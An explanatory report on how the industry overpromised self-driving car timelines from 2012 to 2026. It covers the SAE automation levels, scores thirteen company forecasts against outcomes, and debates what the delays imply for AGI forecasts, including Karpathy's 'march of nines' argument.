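# Self-Driving Car Timelines and the Overestimation of AI

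## What counts as a self-driving car

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the work of a human driver. Engineers have built experimental versions since the 1980s, and since 2020 people in a growing number of cities have been able to hail a driverless taxi. Between about 2012 and 2019, carmakers, technology companies and some experts said that fully self-driving cars would arrive between 2018 and 2021. Many people took this to mean a car they could buy and send anywhere, but they instead got a taxi service, years late, that operates only within mapped parts of certain cities.

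The episode has become the standard example of an overestimated AI capability, and people cite it whenever someone predicts a date for the next one. They disagree about what to conclude from it. Some think it shows how AI forecasts go wrong in general, because a system that works most of the time looks nearly finished when it is not. Others think driving is unlike most AI tasks, because a mistake can kill a stranger and a city can refuse permission. To judge between these views, we first need to know what the forecasters were predicting, since people use "self-driving" to mean different things.

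### The six levels

Companies and regulators mostly use terms from SAE International, an engineering body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, which differ in how the software and the person divide the driving.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing lasting; at most a warning or an emergency stop | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
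| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects at once | Traffic jam assist |
| 3 | Does all the driving, within limits | May look away, but must take over when alerted | A motorway feature that drives in a jam and hands back when the jam clears |
| 4 | Does all the driving and brings the car to a safe stop if something fails, within limits | Nothing | A driverless taxi in one part of a city |
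| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | Nothing | None on sale |

The levels describe features, so one car can have a Level 1 feature for country roads and a Level 3 feature for motorway jams. The car's level at any moment is the level of whichever feature is on.

For the history of the forecasts, the important step is from Level 2 to Level 4. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as its example of Level 2. This feature combines adaptive cruise control with software that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take control without warning. SAE International accepts that a Level 2 feature will fail to recognise some events, because catching them is the driver's job. If such a feature made one dangerous mistake every thousand miles, it would be convenient with an alert driver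 but unsafe with nobody watching, even though the software was the same.

A Level 4 system must also handle its own failures. If a computer or sensor fails, the software has to reach a "minimal risk condition". It might turn on the hazard lights, steer to the shoulder, park and call for help. At Level 3, a person has to take over and may have only several seconds' notice. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, distinguishes having to drive when prompted "in order to maintain safety" from having to drive when prompted "in order to reach your destination". Level 4 begins roughly where the only prompts are of the second kind, which someone asleep in the driver's seat can safely ignore.

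People still disagree about whether a company can reach Level 4 by steadily improving a Level 2 product. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reported in August 2026 that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google, calls that route a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in this dispute because its rival Tesla is taking that route. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported the same month that Tesla's taxis in Austin appeared to be running without a person on board to monitor them. If so, the route can work at least sometimes, though one city is limited evidence.

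### Operating limits, and the people who remain

Every system below Level 5 has *operating limits*, which are the places, roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain". SAE International's examples include a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

A car's level of automation means little without the conditions in which the system is designed to drive. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, yet a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. A company can therefore announce Level 4 earlier by restricting the area, speed or hours of driving until its system works. Limits may also come from commercial caution, so a small service area doesn't prove that the software is weak. Even a Level 5 car may pull over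 and wait in a white-out snowstorm or on a flooded road, where an ordinary driver would also have to stop.

In this report, *full autonomy* means driving with no human in the car responsible for it, either everywhere (Level 5) or within limits (Level 4). A *robotaxi* is a car that carries passengers with no human driver on board. Before a company runs one, it usually tests the car with a *safety driver*, who sits inside, watches the system and can take over. Waymo (2026) described the usual order in July, when it announced its plans for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. The car first drives with a "specialist" behind the wheel, then carries employees with no one in the driver's seat, and then carries the public.

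SAE International classifies a test car by the level its makers designed it to reach, so a prototype with a safety driver can already count as Level 4. The manufacturer assigns the level, and no test exists that would settle it. A company could therefore truthfully say in 2018 that it had Level 4 cars on the road, even if every car had a paid safety driver in it.

A driverless car may still rely on people elsewhere. In *remote assistance*, they respond to the car's requests for help or tell it what to do, without necessarily steering it. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed, but the software still does the driving. If the worker steers and brakes from a distance, that is remote driving, which SAE International does not count as automation.

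Companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 or so. They reply to requests from the cars but do not watch them continuously, and the software can reject their advice. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that remote staff at the trucking company Aurora cannot drive its trucks. Tesla told Markey in its own letter that its staff may drive a stuck car directly as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

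An *intervention* is when a human corrects, instructs or takes over from the system, from the driver's seat or from an office. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) that a service that needs remote interventions falls short of what Level 4 promises. He is mistaken under the wording of the standard, since the car that stops for the bag is a Level 4 car. His complaint is stronger against the public promise of a car that needed no further human input, and against the business case, which depends on not paying people to help with the driving. How much stronger depends on how often humans have to help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often they do, and all seven declined to answer.

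### How the car drives

When a car comes up behind a cyclist, with a delivery van parked a little further on, it first has to sense the scene. Cameras, and in some cars lasers and radar, produce raw measurements. Recognition software turns these into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a cyclist moving at 10 miles per hour and a stationary van. Other software works out the car's own position to within a fraction of a lane's width.

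The software next predicts how the scene will change. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van but might brake behind it, and the van's door might open, so the software assigns a probability to each of several possible paths. Planning software then compares the car's options, such as overtaking now or hanging back, against those paths, traffic law and the passengers' comfort, and in this case selects hanging back. Control software converts the plan into a steering angle and a brake pressure. The cycle repeats many times a second with fresh measurements.

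A mistake at one stage of this chain affects the stages after it. If the recognition software labels the cyclist a signpost, the prediction software will predict that it stays put, and even a faultless planner will overtake too close. Engineers long built each stage separately, which let them find the stage at fault. In 2024, Tesla switched to a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. Such a network can learn behavior that nobody thought to program, but its errors are harder to trace.

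### Lasers and maps, or cameras alone

The two best-known American developers disagree about the first step, sensing. Waymo's cars combine several kinds of sensor. The best known is *lidar*, which sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 400 nanoseconds has travelled 120 metres there and back, and the object is 60 metres away. Millions of these measurements make a three-dimensional picture of the street, by day or night.

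Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and a set of microphones, with a range of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). According to Waymo (2026), the cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Lidar measures exact distances, which matter most when a pedestrian or an opening car door is close by. Radar measures both distance and speed and keeps working in rain and snow, and the microphones often pick up a siren before the ambulance is in view. The sensors overlap so that when glare or road grime spoils a camera's image, the lidar and radar still return usable measurements. This is Waymo's account of its own product, but the physics is not in doubt.

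Waymo also maps each city in detail before it opens a service there. The map records lanes, kerbs, signals and signs, so the software starts each trip with data on the street's permanent features and can focus on what moves or has changed.

Tesla relies on cameras. It began dropping radar from its new cars in 2021, its production cars have no lidar, and it does not prepare a Waymo-style map of each city. The argument for this design is that people drive with their eyes, so good enough software should be able to drive using images. Cameras are also cheap enough for Tesla to fit them to every car it sells, which lets it collect examples of unusual situations from customers all over the world. But its software has to infer distances from images, while lidar measures them directly.

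A company that maps cities one at a time is building a Level 4 service, which can open in one district before it is available elsewhere. A car with cameras and no special map can in principle drive on any road, which is why Tesla could sell the idea of a private car that goes everywhere. But its software has to handle a far wider range of roads before anyone can stop watching it.

### From Pittsburgh to Google

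Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh started a series of experimental vehicles called Navlab in 1984. The first was a van packed with computers. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer one of these vehicles, using camera images paired with a human driver's steering. This was an early form of the method the industry uses today. In 1995, Pomerleau and a colleague, Todd Jochem, rode a later Navlab minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Software steered for 98.2% of the roughly 2,850 miles, and the two men steered for the other fifty or so. They also worked the pedals, so the system would be Level 1 under SAE International's later scheme.

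DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, made the next push by offering prize money for driverless vehicles that could finish a course. In March 2004, contestants attempted a route of about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best got a little over seven miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, with a Stanford University team in first place. In November 2007, DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air base in California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won. The field had gone from seven miles of empty desert to simulated city traffic in under four years, and people who saw that progress understandably came to expect the rest soon.

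Google hired several of them for a project that began in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. Its first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes on California roads without a human taking over, which the team achieved in 2010. Google spent $1.1 billion on the project between 2009 and 2015. In the autumn of 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. The ride achieved full autonomy within limits on a public road, five years before the date many companies were by then giving for it, but it was only one ride.

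### One word, several cars

SAE International advises against the term "self-driving" because people use it for a vehicle with no driver present, for one in which no user is driving, and for one in which software does any part of the driving.

The forecasts also used "self-driving car" to mean different things. Brooks recalls that the phrase first suggested a family car that would take its owner anywhere on command, and that by 2026 people used it for a driverless taxi service. The meaning had begun to change before the forecast deadlines arrived. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* compared a 2015 headline, which told readers they would become permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, with the car Ford was by then planning for 2021. Ford's car would operate in one area of a city, with a cap on its speed, and would not be for sale. Meanwhile, Tesla was using the name "Full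 Self-Driving" to sell a feature for private cars that, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey noted in 2026, still required constant human supervision.

Whether a forecast of "self-driving cars by 2020" came true depends on what "self-driving" meant. If it meant a car that steers and brakes while its driver stays alert, the forecast came true years early. If it meant a driverless taxi that operates within set limits, it came true in October 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area, but nowhere else in the United States. If it meant a private car that goes anywhere with nobody responsible for the driving, it was still false six years later.

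## What companies promised for 2018 to 2021, and what they delivered

Several of the promises were more careful than the headlines people remember, which makes them easier to score. Ford and General Motors (GM), for example, promised fleets of Level 4 taxis, which drive themselves only within set limits, by a specific year. Both companies missed their dates, so the disappointment can't be explained mainly by the public having expected a car that goes anywhere.

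The table scores thirteen well-known promises. "Late and narrower" means something of the promised kind arrived after the target date and with tighter limits than the speaker suggested. Delays are counted from the end of the promised year.

| Who and when | Promise | Level implied | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google, September 2012 | People can "experience" a self-driving car within five years | 4 | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 | Late and narrower, 3 years |
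| Nissan, August 2013 | Several "commercially-viable" autonomous models | Not stated | 2020 | No carmaker had a fully autonomous car on sale | Not kept |
| BMW, July 2016 | Fully automated cars in series production, and city fleets | 3 to 5 | 2021 | No such fleet | Not kept |
| Ford, August 2016 | A high-volume taxi with no steering wheel or pedals | 4 | 2021 | Ford closed its software developer in 2022 | Not kept |
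| John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 4 | 2021 | Human drivers still gave most rides | Not kept |
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 5 | 2017 | A private team made the trip in early 2026, supervising the car | Late and narrower, 8 years |
| Business Insider, 2016 | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | Mixed | 2020 | No fully autonomous car on sale | Not kept on the strict reading |
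| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 3 | 2020 | Launched in March 2021 | Late, 3 months |
| Uber, November 2017 | Buys up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos | 4 | 2019 to 2021 | Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 | Not kept |
| GM, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in several dense cities | 4 | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in one city in June 2022 | Late and narrower, 2½ years |
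| Waymo, May 2018 | A self-driving taxi service that the public can hail by app | 4 | 2018 | Open to the public without safety drivers in October 2020 | Late and narrower, 2 years |
| Waymo and Fiat Chrysler, May 2018 | Up to 62,000 more minivans for Waymo's fleet | 4 | From late 2018, no end date | Waymo's whole fleet was about 3,000 cars in 2026 | Not kept |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis | 4 or 5 | 2020 | First paying passengers in June 2025, with a monitor in each car | Not kept |

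None of the thirteen came true on time. A list like this probably exaggerates the failure rate, because people remember famous misses better than quiet successes. Brooks (2020) checked a list that predates the outcomes, a collection of industry predictions as it stood in March 2017. By January 2020, none had come true, and executives had already pushed back some of the dates that were still to come.

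The companies were moderately wrong about when the first driverless taxi service would arrive, and much more wrong about how fast it would expand. Promises that such a service would exist came true two or three years late, while promises about numbers (high volume, most rides, a million cars) did not come true at all. Fiat Chrysler had delivered 600 minivans to Waymo when the two companies announced the order for up to 62,000, so the plan allowed for growth of about a hundredfold. Eight years later, the fleet was about five times as large.

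### The wording of the promises

Brin's predictions held up fairly well. At Google's headquarters on 25 September 2012, as California's governor signed a bill to allow the testing of driverless cars, he told the audience that they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would experience the technology (Mountain View Voice, 2012). *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reported a looser forecast from the same event, that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. By that forecast, Waymo's Phoenix service arrived two years early, though only in one area. Brin also acknowledged the cars' weaknesses. They had gone about 50,000 miles without a human stepping in for safety, which he called not good enough, and a person still had to take over in construction zones.

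The carmakers were less frank. Nissan (2013) didn't say what level of automation its 2020 models would have. It offered the prospect of "true independence" for elderly and disabled people, which would require a car that nobody has to supervise, but it also described the technology as an extension of its existing safety features. BMW Group (2016), working with the chipmaker Intel and the camera specialist Mobileye, was more exact. It set out the steps as "eyes off" (Level 3), "mind off" (Level 4) and "driver off" (Level 5), and expected self-driving fleets by 2021. No fully autonomous cars were on the market at the start of 2020, according to Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* (2020). A year later, the Level 4 cars that Gizmodo could cite belonged to robotaxi developers such as Waymo, Cruise and China's Baidu.

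GM's president, Dan Ammann, told investors that GM would be ready to deploy robotaxis on a large scale in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change". Sage and Lienert (2017), in *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars*, also reported that the prototypes Cruise had shown to reporters that week drove cautiously through busy streets and had trouble with double-parked cars and traffic cones. Extending the current rate of change to 2019 meant assuming that the remaining problems were no harder than the ones already solved. According to AP, GM said that its taxis would have no backup driver, but it would not say how many there would be or in which cities.

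The minivan order was looser still. FCA (2018), Fiat Chrysler's American company, announced an agreement to add "up to" 62,000 vehicles, which set a maximum but no minimum. Fortune (2018) noted that Waymo gave no details of the terms. Marking the promise as not kept is therefore a little harsh, but informed people did take the number seriously. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) recalled being excited by the announcement because he believed the technology was close to large-scale commercial use.

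The same announcement included a firmer claim that there would be a public taxi service by the end of 2018. According to Brooks, every such service still had safety drivers on board and took only approved riders at that point. In 2019, Waymo began carrying some passengers without a driver in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. By the end of that year, the service had about 1,500 users a month and still did not run in the rain.

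Lyft and Uber were further from delivering. John Zimmer, in *Lyft Co-Founder*, predicted that a fully autonomous fleet would provide most Lyft rides across the country within five years. Krisher (2016) reported in *Exec* that Lyft was then testing cars with GM in San Francisco and Phoenix, so Lyft was forecasting the progress of technology it did not control. Uber's plan to buy up to 24,000 Volvos had the same loophole as Waymo's order, and Uber left the self-driving business before the delivery period ended.

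The figure of 10 million cars by 2020 came from a 2016 Business Insider forecast. As Gizmodo pointed out in 2021, the forecast did not expect all of them to be fully autonomous, a qualification that later writers dropped. By 2017, according to Hagerty, experts in the press were repeating the number as a reliable estimate for American roads. *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?* (Piper, 2020) quoted the headline as an example of what people had expected. If the count included cars that steer and brake under supervision, the forecast may not have been far off. But Business Insider also expected cars that could handle every situation on the road without a driver's help to "debut in 2019", and that did not happen.

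### Ford's car without a steering wheel

Ford's promise is the easiest to follow because Ford specified the product. On 16 August 2016, its chief executive, Mark Fields, announced that Ford would produce a Level 4 car in high volume for ride-hailing fleets in 2021, with no steering wheel or pedals. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) reproduced the press release. Raj Nair, the chief technical officer, said Ford would skip Level 3 because handing control between software and driver was too problematic. Ford planned to develop full autonomy separately from its driver-assistance features.

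To support the plan, Ford invested $75 million in the lidar maker Velodyne, made deals with three smaller technology firms and promised to double its Silicon Valley staff. It also expected to have about 30 test cars by the end of 2016, which would be the largest test fleet of any carmaker. Ford then had five years to go from 30 prototypes to mass production of a vehicle that no human could drive. Private buyers would have to wait several years beyond 2021, according to Alexander (2016), in *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future*.

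In 2017 Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a start-up that would develop the self-driving system. On 9 April 2019 Jim Hackett, who had replaced Fields, told the Detroit Economic Club, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Transport Topics' *Ford CEO Jim Hackett Tamps Down Expectations for First Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reported that he kept the 2021 date but said the car's uses would be narrow and "geo-fenced" (confined to a set area) "because the problem is so complex".

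The geo-fence was not a new limit, because Level 4 had meant operating limits from the start. Hackett retreated further by giving up high volume, and with it the comparison Fields had drawn in 2016 with Ford's moving assembly line.

Volkswagen became an equal partner in Argo in 2020, but the car had not arrived by the end of 2021. AP (2022) reported that Ford disbanded Argo in October 2022 and took an accounting charge of $2.7 billion. According to Just Auto, Ford acknowledged that in 2017 it had expected to bring Level 4 broadly to market by 2021. Its new chief executive, Jim Farley, called profitable full autonomy at scale "a long way off". On the earnings call, Ford cited an estimate that the industry had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 without anyone defining a profitable business model at scale (Equibles, 2022).

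Ford then moved its effort to advanced Level 2 and Level 3 features, returning to the incremental route it had rejected in 2016, including the handover Nair had wanted to avoid. Hackett had blamed the failure on the difficulty of the problem, but Farley's team later put at least as much weight on profit. Both explanations may well be true, but a company writing off billions has an interest in saying that nobody else could have made the money back either.

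### Musk's moving date

Musk made two of the best-known promises in the table. In October 2016 he said that every car Tesla was then making had Level 5 capability (Fehrenbacher, 2016). He also said that by the end of 2017 one of them would drive from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square and then park itself, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2016). In February 2018 he thought the trip was three to six months away.

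Tesla did not make the trip on either schedule. Around the start of 2026, Tesla owner David Moss reported that his car had driven 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, without him ever taking over (CleanTechnica, 2026). A few weeks later, a private team covered the route Musk had named, also without intervening, according to The Drive.

Both cars used a product that requires a supervising driver, so these drives were not fully autonomous. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) puts Moss's unbroken run at more than 12,000 miles. That is impressive but weak evidence about safety. A system that needed the driver to intervene once every 12,000 miles on average would still have a better than one-in-three chance of completing a run of that length without help. Moss is also one of a great many owners, and their ordinary trips do not make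 the news.

At an investor event on 22 April 2019, Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis in service "next year for sure". Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* recounted that he expected Tesla to be satisfied with the technology by the second quarter of 2020, after which regulators would have to approve it. In 2020 Tesla's software still needed a driver watching it, so regulators were not to blame for the first missed deadline. Tesla began running some taxis with nobody on board to monitor them in January 2026, about five years late and with far fewer than a million cars.

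Musk repeatedly missed his own dates for full autonomy. In December 2015 he expected it in about two years. In November 2018 he expected it in 2019, and in July 2020 he was confident of having the basic functions of Level 5 that year. He named the current year again in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Between the end of 2015 and the middle of 2023, his target date moved six years later, while the wait he predicted shrank from two years to less than six months. Someone learning from the misses would have allowed more time after each one. Tesla finally met a date he gave in January 2025, for a paid service in Austin that June, but he had promised it would be unsupervised and it opened with monitors on board. By July he was predicting autonomous ride-hailing for half the US population by the end of the year, which did not happen.

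### Reasons to name an early year

People close to the industry most often cite fear of being left behind as the motive. Autocar blamed a "fear of missing out" that Californian technology firms set off among carmakers and consultants helped to spread. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, wrote in 2019 that car executives were worn down by being told daily that they were "dinosaurs". James Hodgson of ABI Research told Calem (2020), in *What's Holding up Self-Driving Cars?*, that carmakers felt pushed into robotaxis because the business might otherwise go to outsiders such as Waymo. These judgements came after the fact, but at least one analyst saw the pressure building at the time. When Musk announced the coast-to-coast drive, Mike Ramsey of the research firm Gartner predicted that a success would leave other carmakers saying "we are so far behind!", according to SupplyChainBrain's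 *Tesla Challenges Regulators to Catch up to Driverless Car Technology* (2016).

The dates offer some evidence that the companies were following one another. Nissan, Baidu and the partnership of Daimler and Bosch all gave 2020, while Ford, BMW and Lyft all gave 2021. These companies had very different amounts of experience, so one would expect their dates to vary more if each had based its date on its own engineering. Electrek remarked in 2016 that Ford's year was in line with most of the industry. But the dates may also have been similar because the companies were all watching the same advances in image recognition, and because carmakers plan new models several years ahead, which made about 2021 the obvious date for a carmaker to announce in 2016.

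The evidence that share prices motivated the promises is mixed. GM earned its profits from trucks and SUVs, but investors had been bidding up its shares on hopes for electric and self-driving cars, as Sage and Lienert reported. Ammann told investors that one robotaxi could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, against about $30,000 for a car that GM sold. Yet GM's shares fell by more than 1.5% that afternoon while the wider market rose. Tesla's stock also sank after its robotaxi event, according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019). Musk had shown investors a slide of what owners might earn from their cars, and said of some of the figures, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there". He was talking about the earnings rather than the date, but the remark does not suggest much care. Investors' enthusiasm may explain why a company wanted to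 be seen developing self-driving cars, but it explains less well why the company chose 2019 over 2022.

Early dates had other uses. Ford announced its 2021 car together with its plan to hire in Silicon Valley, where it competed with Google for engineers. Brin made his forecast at the signing of the California bill, which Google had lobbied for. Ammann wanted to be first because cars on the road would collect the experience that improved the software, and he told investors that getting onto "that learning curve" early was important. Being wrong also carried little legal penalty. Tesla investors sued over Musk's timelines in 2023, and in September 2024 a judge dismissed the case, accepting that his statements were "puffery", or optimism too vague to count as fraud.

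All of this evidence is circumstantial. An internal engineering estimate with a later date than the one the company published would be better proof. The companies' investments also suggest sincere belief. Ford committed $1 billion to Argo, and GM paid an estimated $1 billion for Cruise in 2016, before either startup had a product to sell. The motives probably better explain why executives announced their hopes so loudly and left out the caveats than why they had those hopes.

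### The cautious firms

Some companies set later targets. In 2014, when others were predicting 2020, Daimler's chairman said that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025. But his successor announced a "reality check" in November 2019, as Brooks recorded, because making the cars safe had proved harder than Daimler first thought.

Honda came closest to keeping its promise because it promised the least. In 2017 it aimed for a Level 3 car by 2020, and it launched one in March 2021. A Level 3 car can leave the hardest situations to a human driver, whereas Ford and GM had promised cars that needed no driver.

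The most accurate forecast of the period may have come from McKinsey & Company, whose 2017 report Gizmodo quoted at length. McKinsey expected Level 4 vehicles within five years, at first only for particular uses in particular places, which closely matches Waymo's service in Phoenix. McKinsey also warned that proving such systems safe might take years, because they would first have to encounter many uncommon situations.

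## The case that the delay teaches a general lesson about AI

People now cite the missed dates for self-driving cars when they argue about how soon *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, will arrive. Those who see a general lesson in driving often make three claims at once. The most modest is that demonstrations are misleading, because a system can perform perfectly in one and still be years from a usable product. A stronger claim is that reliability comes slowly in every field, including programming. The strongest is that AGI is therefore far off. Each claim needs its own evidence, since someone can believe that demonstrations are misleading and still expect AGI soon.

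The argument carries the most weight coming from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He made it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

### One perfect ride

In about 2014, a friend who worked on Google's self-driving project arranged a ride for Karpathy around Palo Alto, California. The drive was perfect, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public until six years later.

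Karpathy's explanation is that a demonstration has to work once, while a product has to work nearly every time. He told an audience of programmers, "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()" (Wang, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*). In several programming languages, "any" returns true if at least one item on a list passes a test, and "all" returns true only if every item does.

One flawless ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is reliable. A car that completes 90% of its rides without a mistake would probably give a passenger a flawless trip, and a car that fails once in a million rides would hardly do better, so the passenger couldn't tell them apart. Thirty flawless rides in a row would be more informative, since the worse car would manage that only about 4% of the time. But even thirty rides are almost no help in telling whether a car fails once in a thousand trips or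 once in a million. Demonstration rides are weaker evidence still, because the people who stage them usually choose the route.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak explained why the remaining work is hard to see in advance. He was commenting on *Self-driving car bets* (Christiano, 2023), an essay by an AI researcher who had just lost a series of bets that robotaxis would be running in ten American cities by July 2023. Barak wrote that people often see correctly that a technology is about to solve some problem X, which they take to be the main obstacle to a practical use. Once engineers have solved X, they discover many "smaller" problems, Z1, Z2, Z3 and so on, that also stand in the way. In driving, X might be recognising cars and pedestrians in camera images, and one of the Zs was people stopping robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them.

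If Barak is right, forecasts made while X is still unsolved will be too early, because planners can't schedule work on problems that nobody has met yet. His argument doesn't establish how much too early, though. His other example of a project that consisted of solving all the Zs was the Manhattan Project, which built an atomic bomb in about three years. He drew a fairly limited conclusion from driving, that AI would work as an assistant under human supervision well before it could replace whole jobs.

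Mitchell (2021) opened *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* with the failed predictions for 2020 and looked for the habits of thought behind them. One is the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any impressive result lies on a continuous path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted his brother, who compared it to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. Another is the "wishful mnemonic", a term the computer scientist Drew McDermott used in 1976 for cases where, for example, a programmer names a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and comes to believe that it understands. Mitchell found the same habit in tests of "reading comprehension", where high scores led to headlines that computers read better than people. Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving" fits her description well.

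The pattern is older than the current technology. In 1984 McDermott imagined a collapse in AI funding after "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", and Mitchell recounted that such a collapse began about five years later. The missed dates of 2020 did not cause one. When Patel and Karpathy spoke in 2025, they discussed a building boom that might multiply the world's computing power for AI tenfold within a year or two.

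Timothy B. Lee, who had been excited by Waymo's minivan order, wrote in January 2025 that the mood in the AI industry "feels a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018". Because he was comparing moods, his remark mainly supports the warning that excitement among well-informed people is weak evidence. A driverless service did arrive about two years later, and only the huge fleet did not, so the precedent is less discouraging than it sounds. If AI followed the same course, working products would arrive fairly soon and mass use would come much later.

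Few people dispute that demonstrations are misleading. Christiano, who rejects much of the rest of the lesson, wrote that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than academic tests suggest, and he expects the same gap throughout machine learning. He still gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI could cheaply do the work of human experts of every kind.

### The march of nines

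Karpathy also describes how fast the gap closes. He counts progress in *nines of reliability*. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. In his experience, "every single nine is the same amount of work". He told Patel that the team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines during his five years there.

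If *c* is the work that one nine costs and *p* is the failure rate, the total work is

work = *c* × log₁₀(1/*p*).

Reaching a failure rate of one in ten takes an amount of work *c*, one in a thousand takes 3*c*, and one in a million takes 6*c*. Suppose a team reaches 90% reliability after one year. An observer who extrapolates the percentage will expect the last ten points to take about six weeks. If the product needs 99.9999% reliability, the team has five more years of work. The observer judged the team's speed correctly but measured progress in percentage points instead of tenfold reductions in the failure rate.

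This rule of thumb can be checked roughly against what happened. Patel put the human standard at one mistake every 400,000 miles. Suppose the car of 2014 made a mistake on one ten-mile ride in ten, or once every 100 miles. It would have needed to become 4,000 times more reliable, which is about 3.6 nines. At Tesla's pace of roughly two years per nine, that would take six to nine years, ending between 2020 and 2023. Waymo's public service began in 2020. The match is encouraging, but the starting point is a guess and the pace comes from a different company, so the calculation shows only that the rule gives answers of about the right size.

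Each nine of reliability takes as much work as the last, even though it removes far fewer failures, partly because the remaining failures are rarer and therefore harder to find. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* points out that self-driving engineers consequently needed field trials to gather the data for the next generation of software. A team that depends on field trials can't improve its software much faster than it can put cars on the road. The essay discusses a school of thought called "AI as Normal Technology", whose adherents expect the same constraint to slow AI generally. It would do so in fields where only real use exposes the failures, but it would be much weaker in a field where a computer can generate and check millions of test cases overnight.

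Karpathy's rule also doesn't determine a date, because it fixes the amount of work per nine, and the calendar time depends on how much work people do each year. Suppose a nine takes two years at a constant level of effort. Five nines then take ten years. If the effort doubles every year, the same five nines take less than three and a half. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, made a similar complaint about the whole interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He argued that Karpathy was assuming the decade after 2025 would bring changes at about the rate of the decade before it, even though investment had grown enormously and AI was already speeding up AI research. Zvi's objection seems right whatever the exact numbers, because constant work per nine supports a slow forecast only if effort stays roughly level.

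### Whether software has the same problem

Karpathy told Patel that the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure has serious consequences, and that many jobs aren't like that. One of his easy cases is *vibe coding*, in which someone lets a model write a program and barely looks at the result. But he thinks software that companies actually run is like driving, because one mistake might leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. He called the possible damage "almost unbounded".

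Patel first gave the usual reply, that programmers don't have to go seven years without an error, as drivers roughly do. He then objected that an AI system writes code around the clock, so it would produce seven years' worth of human output in far less time, and at the human error rate a catastrophic error would come correspondingly sooner. Karpathy agreed, and added that software engineering covers far more kinds of situation than driving.

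Patel had a better objection, suggesting that much of the lost decade went into giving cars basic perception and enough common sense to cope with something slightly new, such as a person waving traffic down a different road. Language models already have a good deal of both. Putting one to work in a new profession might then be like moving a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was unsure how much really came "for free", since the models still made many mistakes. The claim that reliability comes slowly probably depends most on this point. If Patel is right, much of the work that went into self-driving cars won't have to be repeated for later applications.

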